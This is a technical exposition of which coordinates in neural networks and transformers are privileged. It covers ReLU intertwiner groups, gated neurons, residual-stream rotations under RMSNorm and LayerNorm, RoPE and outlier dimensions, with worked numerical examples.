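John Wentworth develops this point in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*. He treats a network as a series of states, with each layer computing the next state, x_(i+1) = f_i(x_i). Any reversible function g_i gives another description of the state x_i in new coordinates, x′_i = g_i(x_i). If the next layer first undoes the change, the network's outputs stay the same, just as they do when the change is an invertible matrix. Wentworth proposes that an interpretability tool should assign the same meaning to the network's internal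 structures in either description, which a tool that reads neurons one at a time would not do.

He then works out which kinds of structure would pass it. Suppose a layer turns 512 numbers into 512 others, but its output depends only on a 22-number summary of the input. That summary is still there in any coordinates. The other kind of structure that survives is the pattern of which inputs give the same output. For example, if a function on the numbers 1 to 5 sends three of them to one value and two to another, no relabelling can turn it into a function that sends four to one value and one to another.

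Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and he thinks sparsity should play a large part in the rest. But if every change of coordinates is allowed, some choice will always make a layer's function sparse, so finding sparsity provides no information. He concludes that something must restrict the choice of coordinates, and considers the data, the random initial weights and the training process as candidates.

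One reader replies in the comments that training does single out a basis, or more precisely that the architecture does, because functions such as ReLU act on the standard axes. The reader doesn't expect the data or the initial weights to single one out, because the first linear layer mixes the data's coordinates and the initial weights usually come from a Gaussian distribution that treats all directions alike. An answer in the thread objects that ReLU isn't enough if nonlinear changes of coordinates are also allowed. That is correct, but many of those changes produce layers that no longer consist of a weight matrix followed by ReLU. They preserve the function from input to output but not the way the network calculates it, which is what an analyst of its internals wants to understand.

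Another commenter suggests allowing only changes that leave the result a neural network. For ReLU networks, this permits only reordering and rescaling the neurons, which keep the same set of axes, except in networks that a smaller network could replace. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, for instance, only the sum of their write directions affects the output, and nothing in the network's function determines how to divide that sum between them. The commenter suspects that real networks come close to such cases, since removing many of their neurons often has little effect.

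## Does the network's computation treat neuron directions as special?

In a typical ReLU network, reordering and rescaling are the only changes of coordinates we can make without changing the output, but in a network without nonlinear functions we can make any invertible linear change. If we multiply the first layer's weights and bias by an invertible matrix M, its activations change from h to Mh. Replacing the second layer's weights W_2 with W_2M⁻¹ cancels this change, so the output is the same for every input. We therefore have no reason, based on the network's behaviour, to prefer the coordinates of h over those of Mh.

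Plain gradient descent also preserves this equivalence during training if M is a rotation, but not if M is a stretch. The gradient for the rotated first layer is M times the gradient for the original one, so the rotated weights remain M times the original weights after every step.

### Neurons and concepts as two sets of coordinates

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used this symmetry in 1986 to relate two descriptions of a network. The neural description gives the activation of each unit, or neuron. The conceptual description gives the strength of each concept, which is a pattern of activity over many units. Each unit takes part in many patterns. If there are as many independent patterns as units, the patterns form a basis, and switching between the descriptions is a change of coordinates.

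Let the patterns be the columns of a matrix P. The activations are then a = Pc, where c lists the strengths of the concepts. If one step of a linear network turns a into Wa, the same step turns c into

P⁻¹WPc

which is again a matrix times a vector. Each concept's new strength is a weighted sum of the old strengths, just as each unit's new activation is a weighted sum of the old activations. Someone who saw only the two sets of equations couldn't tell which one described the units.

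An elementwise nonlinearity breaks the equivalence. Take two units, and let the two concepts have the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). With strengths c_1 and c_2, the units have the values c_1 + c_2 and c_1 − c_2. ReLU acts on each unit separately, but its effect on the concepts is

new c_1 = [ReLU(c_1 + c_2) + ReLU(c_1 − c_2)] / 2

new c_2 = [ReLU(c_1 + c_2) − ReLU(c_1 − c_2)] / 2

Suppose only the second concept is present, at strength 1. The units have the values 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. This is the sum of half of each pattern, so both concepts now have strength 0.5, although the first was absent before. If both concepts start at strength 1, the units have the values 2 and 0, and ReLU changes nothing. A concept's strength after ReLU therefore depends on the strengths of both concepts before it, whereas each unit's new value depends only on its own old value.

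The equations for the concepts are still exact, because P is invertible. But in a network with thousands of units, each equation could involve every concept. Smolensky later argued that exact laws simple enough to use generally exist only for the units, and that laws about concepts are approximations.

### Why a later layer can't undo a rotation

In the linear network, the second layer compensated for the change of axes. The weights after a ReLU can't do the same, as a layer with two neurons shows. The table compares ReLU on its own with a layer that rotates the vector 45 degrees anticlockwise before applying ReLU.

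| Input | ReLU alone | Turn by 45°, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

ReLU alone gives (1, 0) for both (1, −1) and (1, 0). After the turn, the same inputs give (√2, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2), which the table shows rounded. No function can map (1, 0) to two different outputs, so no later layer can reproduce the turned layer's outputs from the plain layer's.

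No later map can undo the turn and recover the plain layer's outputs. The turned layer gives (0.71, 0) for both (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), but the plain layer gives a different output for each. A later map that receives (0.71, 0) can return only one of those two outputs, so it would be wrong for at least one of the inputs.

ReLU discards information along the neuron axes by setting negative coordinates to zero, so the output doesn't show how negative they were. Its slope also changes wherever a coordinate crosses zero, and rotating the vector before applying ReLU moves the places where this happens. Someone who could feed vectors into the layer and see the outputs could use those places to find the axes, even without knowing how the program stores the vectors.

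This argument applies to the numbers just before and just after the nonlinearity. The layer's input x can still be written in any coordinates, because changing the weight matrix W in z = Wx + b can compensate for any invertible linear change of x.

The axes of a ReLU layer are therefore a privileged basis in Elhage and colleagues' sense. The four inputs in the table prove that ReLU treats these directions differently from others, but they provide no evidence about features. Researchers also call a basis privileged when training, rather than the architecture, treats its directions differently.

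### Changes that pass through a nonlinearity

A 45-degree turn is only one matrix. Godfrey and colleagues determine all the linear changes that a given nonlinearity σ allows. They look for invertible matrices A for which there is another invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z

Applying A before the nonlinearity then has the same effect as applying B after it, and multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ cancels B. The matrices A with this property form a group, because multiplying two of them or inverting one gives another matrix with the property. This group is called the intertwiner group of σ.

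Setting z to each basis vector e_1, e_2 and so on gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on every entry. If σ(I) is invertible, B must therefore be σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹. For ReLU, this is A with its negative entries replaced by zero. For most matrices A, however, this B doesn't work for every other vector z.

The table gives the results for several functions. The sigmoid is also called the logistic function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope, such as 0.01, whereas ReLU replaces them with zero.

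| Nonlinearity | Allowed changes before it (A) | Matching change after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
| Sigmoid | Reordering | The same reordering |
| ReLU, or leaky ReLU with a slope other than 1 | Reordering, and multiplying each coordinate by a positive factor | The same change |
| Gaussian, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) | Reordering and flipping signs | The reordering without the flips |
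| Power, x^d with d of 2 or more | Reordering, and multiplying each coordinate by any nonzero factor | The same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |

A neuron that squares its input can be rescaled, because multiplying the input by −3 multiplies the activation by 9, and the next layer can divide by 9. A sigmoid neuron can't be rescaled this way, since doubling its input doesn't multiply its output by a fixed factor. None of the nonlinear functions in the table allows a general rotation.

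According to a theorem in the same paper, the ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute the half-lines running from the origin along e_1, e_2, ..., e_n. Also, if every matrix in the group preserves a given finite set of half-lines, then each half-line in that set points along an axis, in the direction e_j or −e_j.

A half-line through (1, 1) can't belong to such a set, because rescaling the second coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on moves it to (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and infinitely many other directions. A half-line through (1, 0) either stays where it is or moves to another axis. So someone who knew only which changes a ReLU layer allows could recover the axes. Reordering alone wouldn't be enough, because it turns (2, 1, 1) only into (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so these three directions also form a finite set that every reordering preserves. A sigmoid layer rules out rotations,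 but this test doesn't identify its axes.

The index and scale of a ReLU neuron are therefore arbitrary, but its axis and sign are not. The sign matters because ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to 0, and no later layer can recover the difference. With their signs flipped, the inputs would give 1 and 2, which keeps the difference.

The group is very small compared with what a linear layer allows. For a ReLU layer as wide as an MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 scale factors and an ordering of the neurons specify a transformation in the group, while a general matrix of that size has 206 million entries.

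Each ReLU layer can have its own reordering and scale factors, as long as the next layer's weights cancel them. Residual connections reduce this freedom because they add a layer's input back to its output, and both vectors in that sum must use the same coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues find that layers joined by residual connections must share the same reordering and scale factors.

Training can also determine a neuron's scale, which the function leaves open. Many training procedures use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights form a vector of length 1 and its outgoing weights a vector of length 4. They contribute 1 + 16 = 17 to that sum. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias while halving the outgoing weights keeps the output the same but reduces the contribution to 4 + 4 = 8. Weight decay therefore favours one scale for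 each neuron, so a trained neuron's scale may be less arbitrary than the group suggests.

The group doesn't measure how much the axes matter. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 1 leaves every number unchanged, so it allows any invertible matrix. With a slope of 0.999 it is still almost linear, but it allows only the matrices that ReLU allows. Rotating the vector before this function and rotating it back afterwards would change the output by at most 0.1 per cent of the vector's length. The basis would therefore be privileged by definition but would hardly matter in practice.

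### The case of gated neurons

The neurons of Llama models don't fit the definition above, because each activation a_i = σ(g_i)·u_i, where σ is SiLU, depends on both a gate g_i and a second number u_i. The same kind of argument still works if we ask which linear changes to the gates and to the u values we could reproduce by applying a matrix B after the multiplication.

If two neurons have gate values of 2 and 0, SiLU gives about 1.76 and exactly 0. The activations are then (1.76, 0) for both u = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1), because the second u value is multiplied by 0. Rotating only the u values by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), and the activations become (1.25, 0) and (0, 0). No operation after the multiplication can reproduce this change, because it would have to turn the same original vector into two different results.

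Changing the gates at the same time doesn't help. Suppose that some new value u′_i mixed two of the old ones, as p·u_1 + q·u_2, with p and q both nonzero. The new activation would be

σ(g′_i)·(p·u_1 + q·u_2)

where g′_i is the new gate. For a matrix B to reproduce this from the old activations, it would have to equal r·σ(g_1)·u_1 + s·σ(g_2)·u_2, with fixed numbers r and s, for all values of the gates and of u. Comparing the terms in u_1 shows that σ(g′_i) must be a constant multiple of σ(g_1). Comparing those in u_2 shows that it must also be a constant multiple of σ(g_2). But g_1 and g_2 can vary independently, so both can't be true.

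Each new u′_i must therefore be a multiple of a single old one and keep the same gate. The multiple can be any nonzero number, including a negative one, because dividing the neuron's write direction by the same number cancels it. The gate can't be rescaled, because SiLU isn't proportional to a stretched or flipped copy of itself.

A gated neuron thus has an arbitrary index, scale and sign, but its axis is still fixed.

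### Testing a rotation on real images

The algebra covers every possible input, but a trained network receives only some of them. If every input to a ReLU layer were positive, ReLU would leave them all unchanged, and any change of axes that kept them positive would not affect the network's output, as long as the next layer reversed it. Whether the axes matter in practice depends on how often the network's real activations fall on both sides of zero, where ReLU bends.

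Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks with five layers and no residual connections. They trained each network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the networks reached about 87 per cent accuracy. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix A, which changed the channels just before the ReLU.

They used two kinds of matrix. One came from the ReLU group and combined a random reordering of the channels with random positive scale factors. The other was a random orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. After applying the matrix, they froze all layers up to and including the chosen one and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. They call the resulting drop in accuracy on held-out images the rotation penalty. They repeated the experiment ten times from different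 random starting points.

The penalty was significantly smaller for matrices from the ReLU group than for random rotations. Matrices from the group reorder and rescale the channels, which also gives the next layer inputs it wasn't trained on, so unfamiliar inputs alone can't explain the difference. After a change from the group, the right weights in the next layer restore the original function exactly, and further training can move towards them. With probability 1, no matrix can compensate for a random rotation on all inputs. The later layers recovered less of the lost accuracy after random rotations, even with as much extra training as the whole network had originally.

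The experiment shows that a trained layer is adapted to the axes on which its ReLU acts, but not that these axes were better than others to begin with. If the researchers had inserted the rotation before training, there would be no reason to expect a penalty, because the usual random initial weights favour no direction and the layer could learn weights that suited the rotated arrangement. The penalty also doesn't imply that each channel has a clear meaning, since a rotation would disrupt channels that respond to mixtures of properties as well.

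### Nonlinear functions without special axes

A network can be nonlinear without having any special axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes functions that change only the length of a vector and leave its direction alone:

f(x) = σ(‖x‖)·x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x/‖x‖ is the vector of length 1 that points the same way. For example, σ could be tanh, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76, so f shrinks the vector to about (0.46, 0.61).

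A rotation R changes the direction of a vector but not its length, so f(Rx) = Rf(x). For example, turning (0.6, 0.8) by 45 degrees gives about (−0.14, 0.99), which f shrinks to (−0.11, 0.75). Applying f first gives (0.46, 0.61), and turning that by 45 degrees gives the same result. The next layer can therefore cancel any rotation, just as it can in a linear network. But f isn't linear, because doubling (0.6, 0.8) gives a vector of length 2, which f shrinks to length 0.96, less than twice the length of 0.76 it gives for (0.6, 0.8).

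This freedom lets an analyst choose the axes after training. Every matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Mathematicians call this the singular value decomposition. Bird applies it to the middle layer of a network with three weight matrices:

W_3 f(W_2 f(W_1x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3

If W_2 = RΛQᵀ, Qᵀ can move back through f into the first layer, and R can move forward through f into the third. The middle matrix becomes Λ, so each coordinate on one side connects to only one on the other, and the network's output doesn't change apart from rounding. This removes about a third of the parameters in a network whose layers each have 1,000 coordinates, and the share approaches half in deeper networks. Bird aims to make it easier to add and remove neurons during training, since the size of each diagonal entry indicates how much its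 connection contributes.

The axes that make the middle layer simple depend on the trained weights. They are useful to an analyst, but the function f doesn't treat them as special. An elementwise nonlinearity, however, fixes its axes before training begins. Most current networks use elementwise functions, which Bird traces to early models of biological neurons. In this view, neurons result from the choice of function and aren't a property of the vector space.

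It is also possible to apply an elementwise function along axes other than the stored ones. The function

R·ReLU(Rᵀx)

measures x along the columns of R, applies ReLU to those measurements, and converts the result back. Its special directions are the columns of R, and the stored coordinates have no special role. Such a layer could learn the same functions as an ordinary ReLU layer, because the weights before and after it could absorb R. The standard basis is special in ordinary networks because their programs apply the nonlinearity directly to the stored numbers, which is also the cheapest way to do it.

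### Special axes can still carry mixed concepts

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that their theorem could justify studying individual neurons, and they test this by measuring how interpretable a network's units remain under rotation. They need a separate test because the theorem is only about the nonlinearity. It holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show what a neuron has learned to represent.

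Two small ReLU networks illustrate this. Each receives the strengths of two concepts, p and q, neither of which is ever negative, and has to return both. One network has two neurons, with activations ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), and passes them on unchanged. The other has three:

a_1 = ReLU(p + q), a_2 = ReLU(p − q), a_3 = ReLU(q − p)

It recovers the concepts as p = (a_1 + a_2 − a_3)/2 and q = (a_1 − a_2 + a_3)/2. If p is 3 and q is 1, the activations are (4, 2, 0), and the formulas give p = (4 + 2 − 0)/2 = 3 and q = (4 − 2 + 0)/2 = 1.

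Both networks return the right answer for every allowed pair of strengths, and both have a privileged basis, since a rotation just before the ReLU would change what they can compute. Each neuron in the two-neuron network carries one concept, whereas every neuron in the three-neuron network depends on both, and an analyst who examined a_1 alone couldn't tell strengths of 3 and 1 from strengths of 1 and 3.

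## Which parts of a transformer have special coordinates?

A transformer applies an elementwise nonlinearity only to the hidden values of its MLP blocks. For every other place, we have to check separately whether the stored axes matter. We use the same test as for a single layer, which is whether we can change the coordinates at that place and adjust the weights around it without changing the output for any input.

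### Changing the coordinates of the residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that every layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product. Leave out normalisation for the moment. Let r be one token's vector in the stream, and let M be any invertible matrix. We can build a network whose stream is always Mr instead of r:

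1. Multiply every embedding by M. The stream now starts at Mr.
2. Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_in M⁻¹. The block receives W_in M⁻¹Mr = W_in r, the same numbers as before, so nothing inside the block changes.
3. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with M W_out. If the block used to add W_out y, the stream is now Mr + M W_out y = M(r + W_out y).
4. This is again M times the old stream, so steps 2 and 3 also work for the next block, and for all later ones.
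5. Replace the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, with W_U M⁻¹. The scores are the same as before.

In Llama 3.1 8B this changes 226 matrices, seven in each of the 32 layers plus the embedding and the unembedding. Every coordinate of the stream has new values, but the model's predictions are the same apart from rounding. All the matrices must use the same M, because the stream is the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs.

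### RMSNorm leaves only rotations

Real transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. Llama models use RMSNorm, which computes

N(r) = r / √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned factor γ_i, called a gain. Here d is the number of coordinates, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the gains, RMSNorm changes only the length of the vector. A rotation Q doesn't change the length, so N(Qr) = QN(r), and the next matrix can undo the rotation as before.

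The gains act on the stored axes, but we can merge them into the matrix that follows. A block that computes W_in diag(γ)N(r), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains, gives the same result if we store W_in diag(γ) as a single matrix and set all the gains to 1. After that we can rotate the stream freely. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the whole network, following the stream from the embedding to the output much as in the steps above.

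We can check this with a two-coordinate stream and a block with one ReLU neuron. In the table, Q turns the vector (3, 4) onto the first axis. To keep the numbers simple, the normalisation divides by the vector's length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor.

| | Stored axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| After normalisation | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
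| Neuron's read direction | (2, −1) | (0.4, −2.2) |
| Neuron's activation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neuron's write direction | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Stream after the block | (5, 4) | (6.2, −1.6) |
| Unembedding weights for one token | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Score for that token, after a final normalisation | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Before the block, the second coordinate of the stream is 4 in one network and 0 in the other, but both networks give the token the same score.

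Stretching the coordinates by different amounts fails this test. If we double the second coordinate, the stream becomes (3, 8) and the matching read direction is (2, −0.5). Without normalisation, the neuron receives 2 in both versions, but with normalisation it receives 2/5 = 0.4 in the original and 2/8.54 ≈ 0.23 in the stretched version. No fixed correction to the weights can fix this, because the error depends on the input. For a stream of (3, 0), for example, the neuron receives 2 after normalisation with or without the stretch. The only stretch that works multiplies the whole stream by one number, which RMSNorm then divides out (except for the effect of ε).

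*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) examines how much of a model's weights an outsider can reconstruct. It makes the same distinction between networks without normalisation, where any invertible matrix can change the coordinates without changing the outputs, and networks with normalisation, where the matrix must be orthogonal. Rotated versions of a network give the same outputs, so someone who sees only the outputs can't recover the stored coordinates.

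The argument requires the normalisation to come before each block, as *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, states. Some designs also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream becomes r + diag(γ)N(W_out y). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the rotation fails in these designs. The rotated stream needs the addition Q diag(γ)N(W_out y), but rotating W_out produces diag(γ)QN(W_out y), and the two generally differ unless all the gains are equal. No later matrix can absorb these gains, because the block adds the result to r first. The stored axes of the residual stream are therefore special in such a model.

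### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

GPT-2 and many other models use LayerNorm instead, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales the vector. If **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by

C = I − **11**ᵀ/d

which removes the part of the vector along **1**. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes the result geometrically: before the gains, every normalised vector lies on a sphere within the plane perpendicular to **1**.

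A rotation that moves **1** changes the result of this step, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. In the example above, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and the neuron receives −3. On the rotated axes the same vector is (5, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1), and the neuron receives 2.6. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check in which 32 random vectors of 64 coordinates were rotated, normalised and rotated back. The largest deviation from normalising without the rotation was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

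LayerNorm still permits nearly all rotations. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so a rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free angles, and 293,761 remain if the rotation must leave **1** in place. The vector **1** makes the same angle with every stored axis, so an operation that singles it out doesn't single out any coordinate.

Ashkboos and colleagues remove even this restriction by rewriting the network. Every read begins by removing the mean, so whatever a block writes along **1** has no effect. We can remove it in advance by multiplying the embeddings and every W_out by C. For example, a write direction of (5, 0, 1) has a mean of 2 and becomes (3, −2, −1). The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction does nothing. This leaves RMSNorm with gains and offsets, which we can merge into the next layer's weights and biases. The rewritten network computes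 the same function, and we can rotate its stream in any way.

The two versions can differ after further training. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives the example of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small corrections to its matrices. A correction that writes along **1** has no effect in the original network, but in the rewritten one it changes the output of every later RMSNorm.

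In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) avoided LayerNorm's small dependence on the axes by training a model with a modified normalisation. This normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, and it has one learned gain for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate, so it works the same way on any perpendicular axes. The model performed as well as one with ordinary LayerNorm, which suggests that transformers of this kind don't need that dependence.

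### Choosing better axes for the stream

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to make models smaller. They rotated the stream onto its principal components and deleted the coordinates that varied least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. They gave each block its own rotation because the principal components differed from block to block. The path that carries the stream past block ℓ therefore needs an extra matrix, Q_(ℓ−1)ᵀQ_ℓ, to convert the stream from one set of axes to the next, and the program has to apply this matrix every time it runs.

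Removing 10 per cent of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 3.69, and removing 25 per cent raised it to 4.60. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The researchers had planned to compare this with pruning the columns or rows with the smallest norms, without rotating first, but they dropped this baseline because perplexity rose into the thousands after they removed just a few columns.

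We would expect this if the information in the stream is spread over all the stored coordinates. But it is weak evidence, because the size of the weights may be a poor guide to which coordinates matter.

### Inside the MLP block

The hidden activations of an MLP block do have special axes, since ReLU and gated neurons allow only reordering and rescaling. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows only reordering. The paper also describes another change that ReLU allows if the layer can have more neurons. For example, we can replace a neuron with two copies whose read directions are 0.3 and 0.7 times the original. If both copies keep the original's write direction, the block's output stays the same, because when the original's activation would be 3, the copies have activations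 of 0.9 and 2.1, which add up to 3.

The contrast with the residual stream has a practical cost for engineers who want to store activations with fewer bits. A single very large coordinate makes this difficult, and a rotation helps by spreading the large value over many coordinates. For the stream, they can merge the rotation into the weights in advance. For the MLP activations, they can merge only half of it. If h is the vector of activations and R a rotation, then

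W_down h = (W_down Rᵀ)(Rh)

so the down projection can absorb Rᵀ. But as *GaugeQuant* (2026) and *DartQuant* (2025) both explain, the weights before the nonlinearity can't absorb R, and the program must compute Rh for every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a general rotation of this size would take 3.5 times as many multiplications as the down projection itself. *DartQuant* therefore uses a Hadamard transform, a particular rotation that a program can compute quickly.

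The block's output has no special axes because it is added directly to the residual stream, so rotating the stream rotates the output too. The output's individual coordinates are therefore no more meaningful than the stream's.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's normalised vector x by three matrices to get a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. It computes scores by taking the dot product of one token's query with another token's key. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which the head uses to average the values. The head then multiplies this average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

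Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. We can therefore multiply every query by any invertible matrix U if we multiply every key by the transpose of its inverse, since

(Uq)·((U⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀUᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹k = q·k

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. If we double the first coordinate of the query and halve that of the key, we get (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), whose dot product is also 5. We can change the coordinates of the values in a similar way. A weighted average is linear, so if we multiply W_V by an invertible matrix V, we can cancel the change by replacing W_O with W_O V⁻¹. The softmax doesn't prevent this, because it acts on the weights given to different tokens and not on the coordinates of the values.

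*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that only these two changes and reordering the heads preserve the function of an attention block, apart from exceptional cases such as two heads with identical scores. An analyst can avoid the arbitrary coordinates by studying the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which stay the same under the changes within a head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues recommend this, and use the names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for what the two products compute.

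In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. *GaugeQuant* points out that heads that share a set must all use the same rotation of the values.

### Rotary position encoding

The scores so far don't depend on where the tokens are in the text. Most recent language models, including the Llama models, add this information by rotary position encoding (RoPE). It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position n, it turns the point in plane i by the angle nφ_i, where

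φ_i = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d)

and d is now the number of coordinates in the head. When the model takes the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n, only the difference between the two angles remains, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. In a head with 128 coordinates, the first of the 64 planes makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the last about every 54,000. (Some models use a larger constant than 10,000, which slows most of the planes down.)

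These turns come between the query and key matrices, so U and its inverse no longer cancel in general. For example, suppose that in one plane the query is (1, 0) and the key is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, and it stays 0 if we double the first coordinate of the query and halve that of the key. But if the distance between the tokens corresponds to a 90-degree turn, the key becomes (−1, 0), and the score is −1 in the original version and −2 in the stretched one.

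The change of coordinates still works if U gives the same result whether we apply it before or after the turn, at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that, in each plane, we can then only turn the queries and keys by the same extra angle, and multiply the queries by a number while dividing the keys by it. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of the 16,384 entries of a general matrix. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so we can still change their coordinates freely.

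RoPE thus makes the planes special but not the axes within them. The first coordinate of a plane has no meaning of its own, because a small rotation within the plane would mix it with the second. But the permitted changes don't alter how much each of the 64 planes contributes to a score. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues listed queries and keys as having no privileged basis. That was correct for the models they studied, which add position information before the query and key matrices, but it needs this qualification for models with RoPE.

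### Tokens, attention patterns and output scores

Some vectors in a transformer have coordinates whose meaning comes from outside the network. We can write an input token as a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token itself and 0 for the rest. In the attention pattern, the table of weights that the softmax produces, the entry in row m and column n is token m's attention weight on token n. Each output score, or logit, corresponds to one possible next token. A rotation would mix the entry for "cat" with the entry for "Tuesday", or the entry for the third token in the text with the entry for the ninth.

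A logit is meaningful only in comparison with the others, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The softmax divides each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the effect of the added number cancels. If there were only two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so would logits of 12 and 11.

### Which coordinates to study one at a time

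| Place | Changes that can leave the output the same | Is a single coordinate a sensible object of study? |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | None, with a fixed vocabulary | Yes, it is a token |
| Residual stream without normalisation | Any invertible matrix, the same at every layer | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm before each block | Any rotation and one overall scale, the same at every layer | No |
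| Residual stream with LayerNorm before each block | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction, or any rotation after rewriting | No |
| Residual stream where a norm with unequal gains follows a block's output | Reordering and sign flips, but not rotations in general | Possibly |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix for the queries, with a matching one for the keys | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A turn and a scale in each plane | No, but a plane is |
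| Attention pattern | None, with fixed token positions | Yes, it is the weight on one token |
| Values | Any invertible matrix for each set of values | No |
| MLP activations | Reordering and, for ReLU and gated neurons, rescaling | Yes, it is a neuron |
| Outputs of attention and MLP blocks | The same as for the residual stream | No |
| Logits | Adding one number to all of them | Yes, compared with other logits |

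A "yes" in the last column means only that the coordinate is a distinct part of the computation. A neuron may still respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

People sometimes call the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream "neurons", which is misleading. An analyst who collects the texts with the largest values of coordinate 100 is studying one direction out of infinitely many, and nothing about the network's function makes that direction special. There is also little room for each coordinate to have its own meaning, because 229,376 neurons have written to the stream by halfway through the model, or 56 for every coordinate. Nanda calls a smaller space between larger ones, like this one, a bottleneck. He also notes that a space without a privileged basis can still have an interpretable one, though an analyst has to find it from the weights or the activations.

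The same problem arises when we compare two models. We can find the counterpart of an MLP neuron in another training run by looking for a single neuron with similar weights, but to match a coordinate of the stream we would first have to find the rotation that aligns the two streams. Working with separately trained GPT-2 models and image transformers, Theus and colleagues rotated one model's stream and reordered its neurons and heads to match the other's. They could then average the two models' weights with little or no loss in performance. Tran and colleagues matched heads and neurons, but when they retrained the whole model, they got this result only on small datasets. How far large models from different training runs learn the same solution in different coordinates is therefore still unclear.

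The argument above applies to what a trained network computes. Training could still treat the residual stream's stored axes differently from other directions, even though the trained network would work equally well in another basis.

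## Why do a few residual-stream coordinates stand out when the architecture treats all directions alike?

In 2022 Tim Dettmers published evidence that a few coordinates in the residual streams of large transformers, called outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the others, by a factor of up to 20. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the same coordinates have extreme values for every input in GPT-2 and Llama models.

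It is surprising that a few coordinates stand out, because we can rotate a trained transformer's residual stream without changing its predictions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Elhage and colleagues, argues that if nothing favours the stored axes, a strong feature should point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream of d coordinates, it should then contribute about 1/√d of its strength to each. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of strength 20 would add or subtract about 0.56 at a typical coordinate. If we find a value of 20 at a single coordinate, something must have singled out the stored axes. It could be a detail of the computation that the rotation argument ignores, such as rounding, or something in the training process.

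### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

Elhage and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on an arbitrary threshold for what counts as large, so they used kurtosis. For an activation vector with coordinates x_i and mean m, it is

κ = average of (x_i − m)⁴ / [average of (x_i − m)²]²

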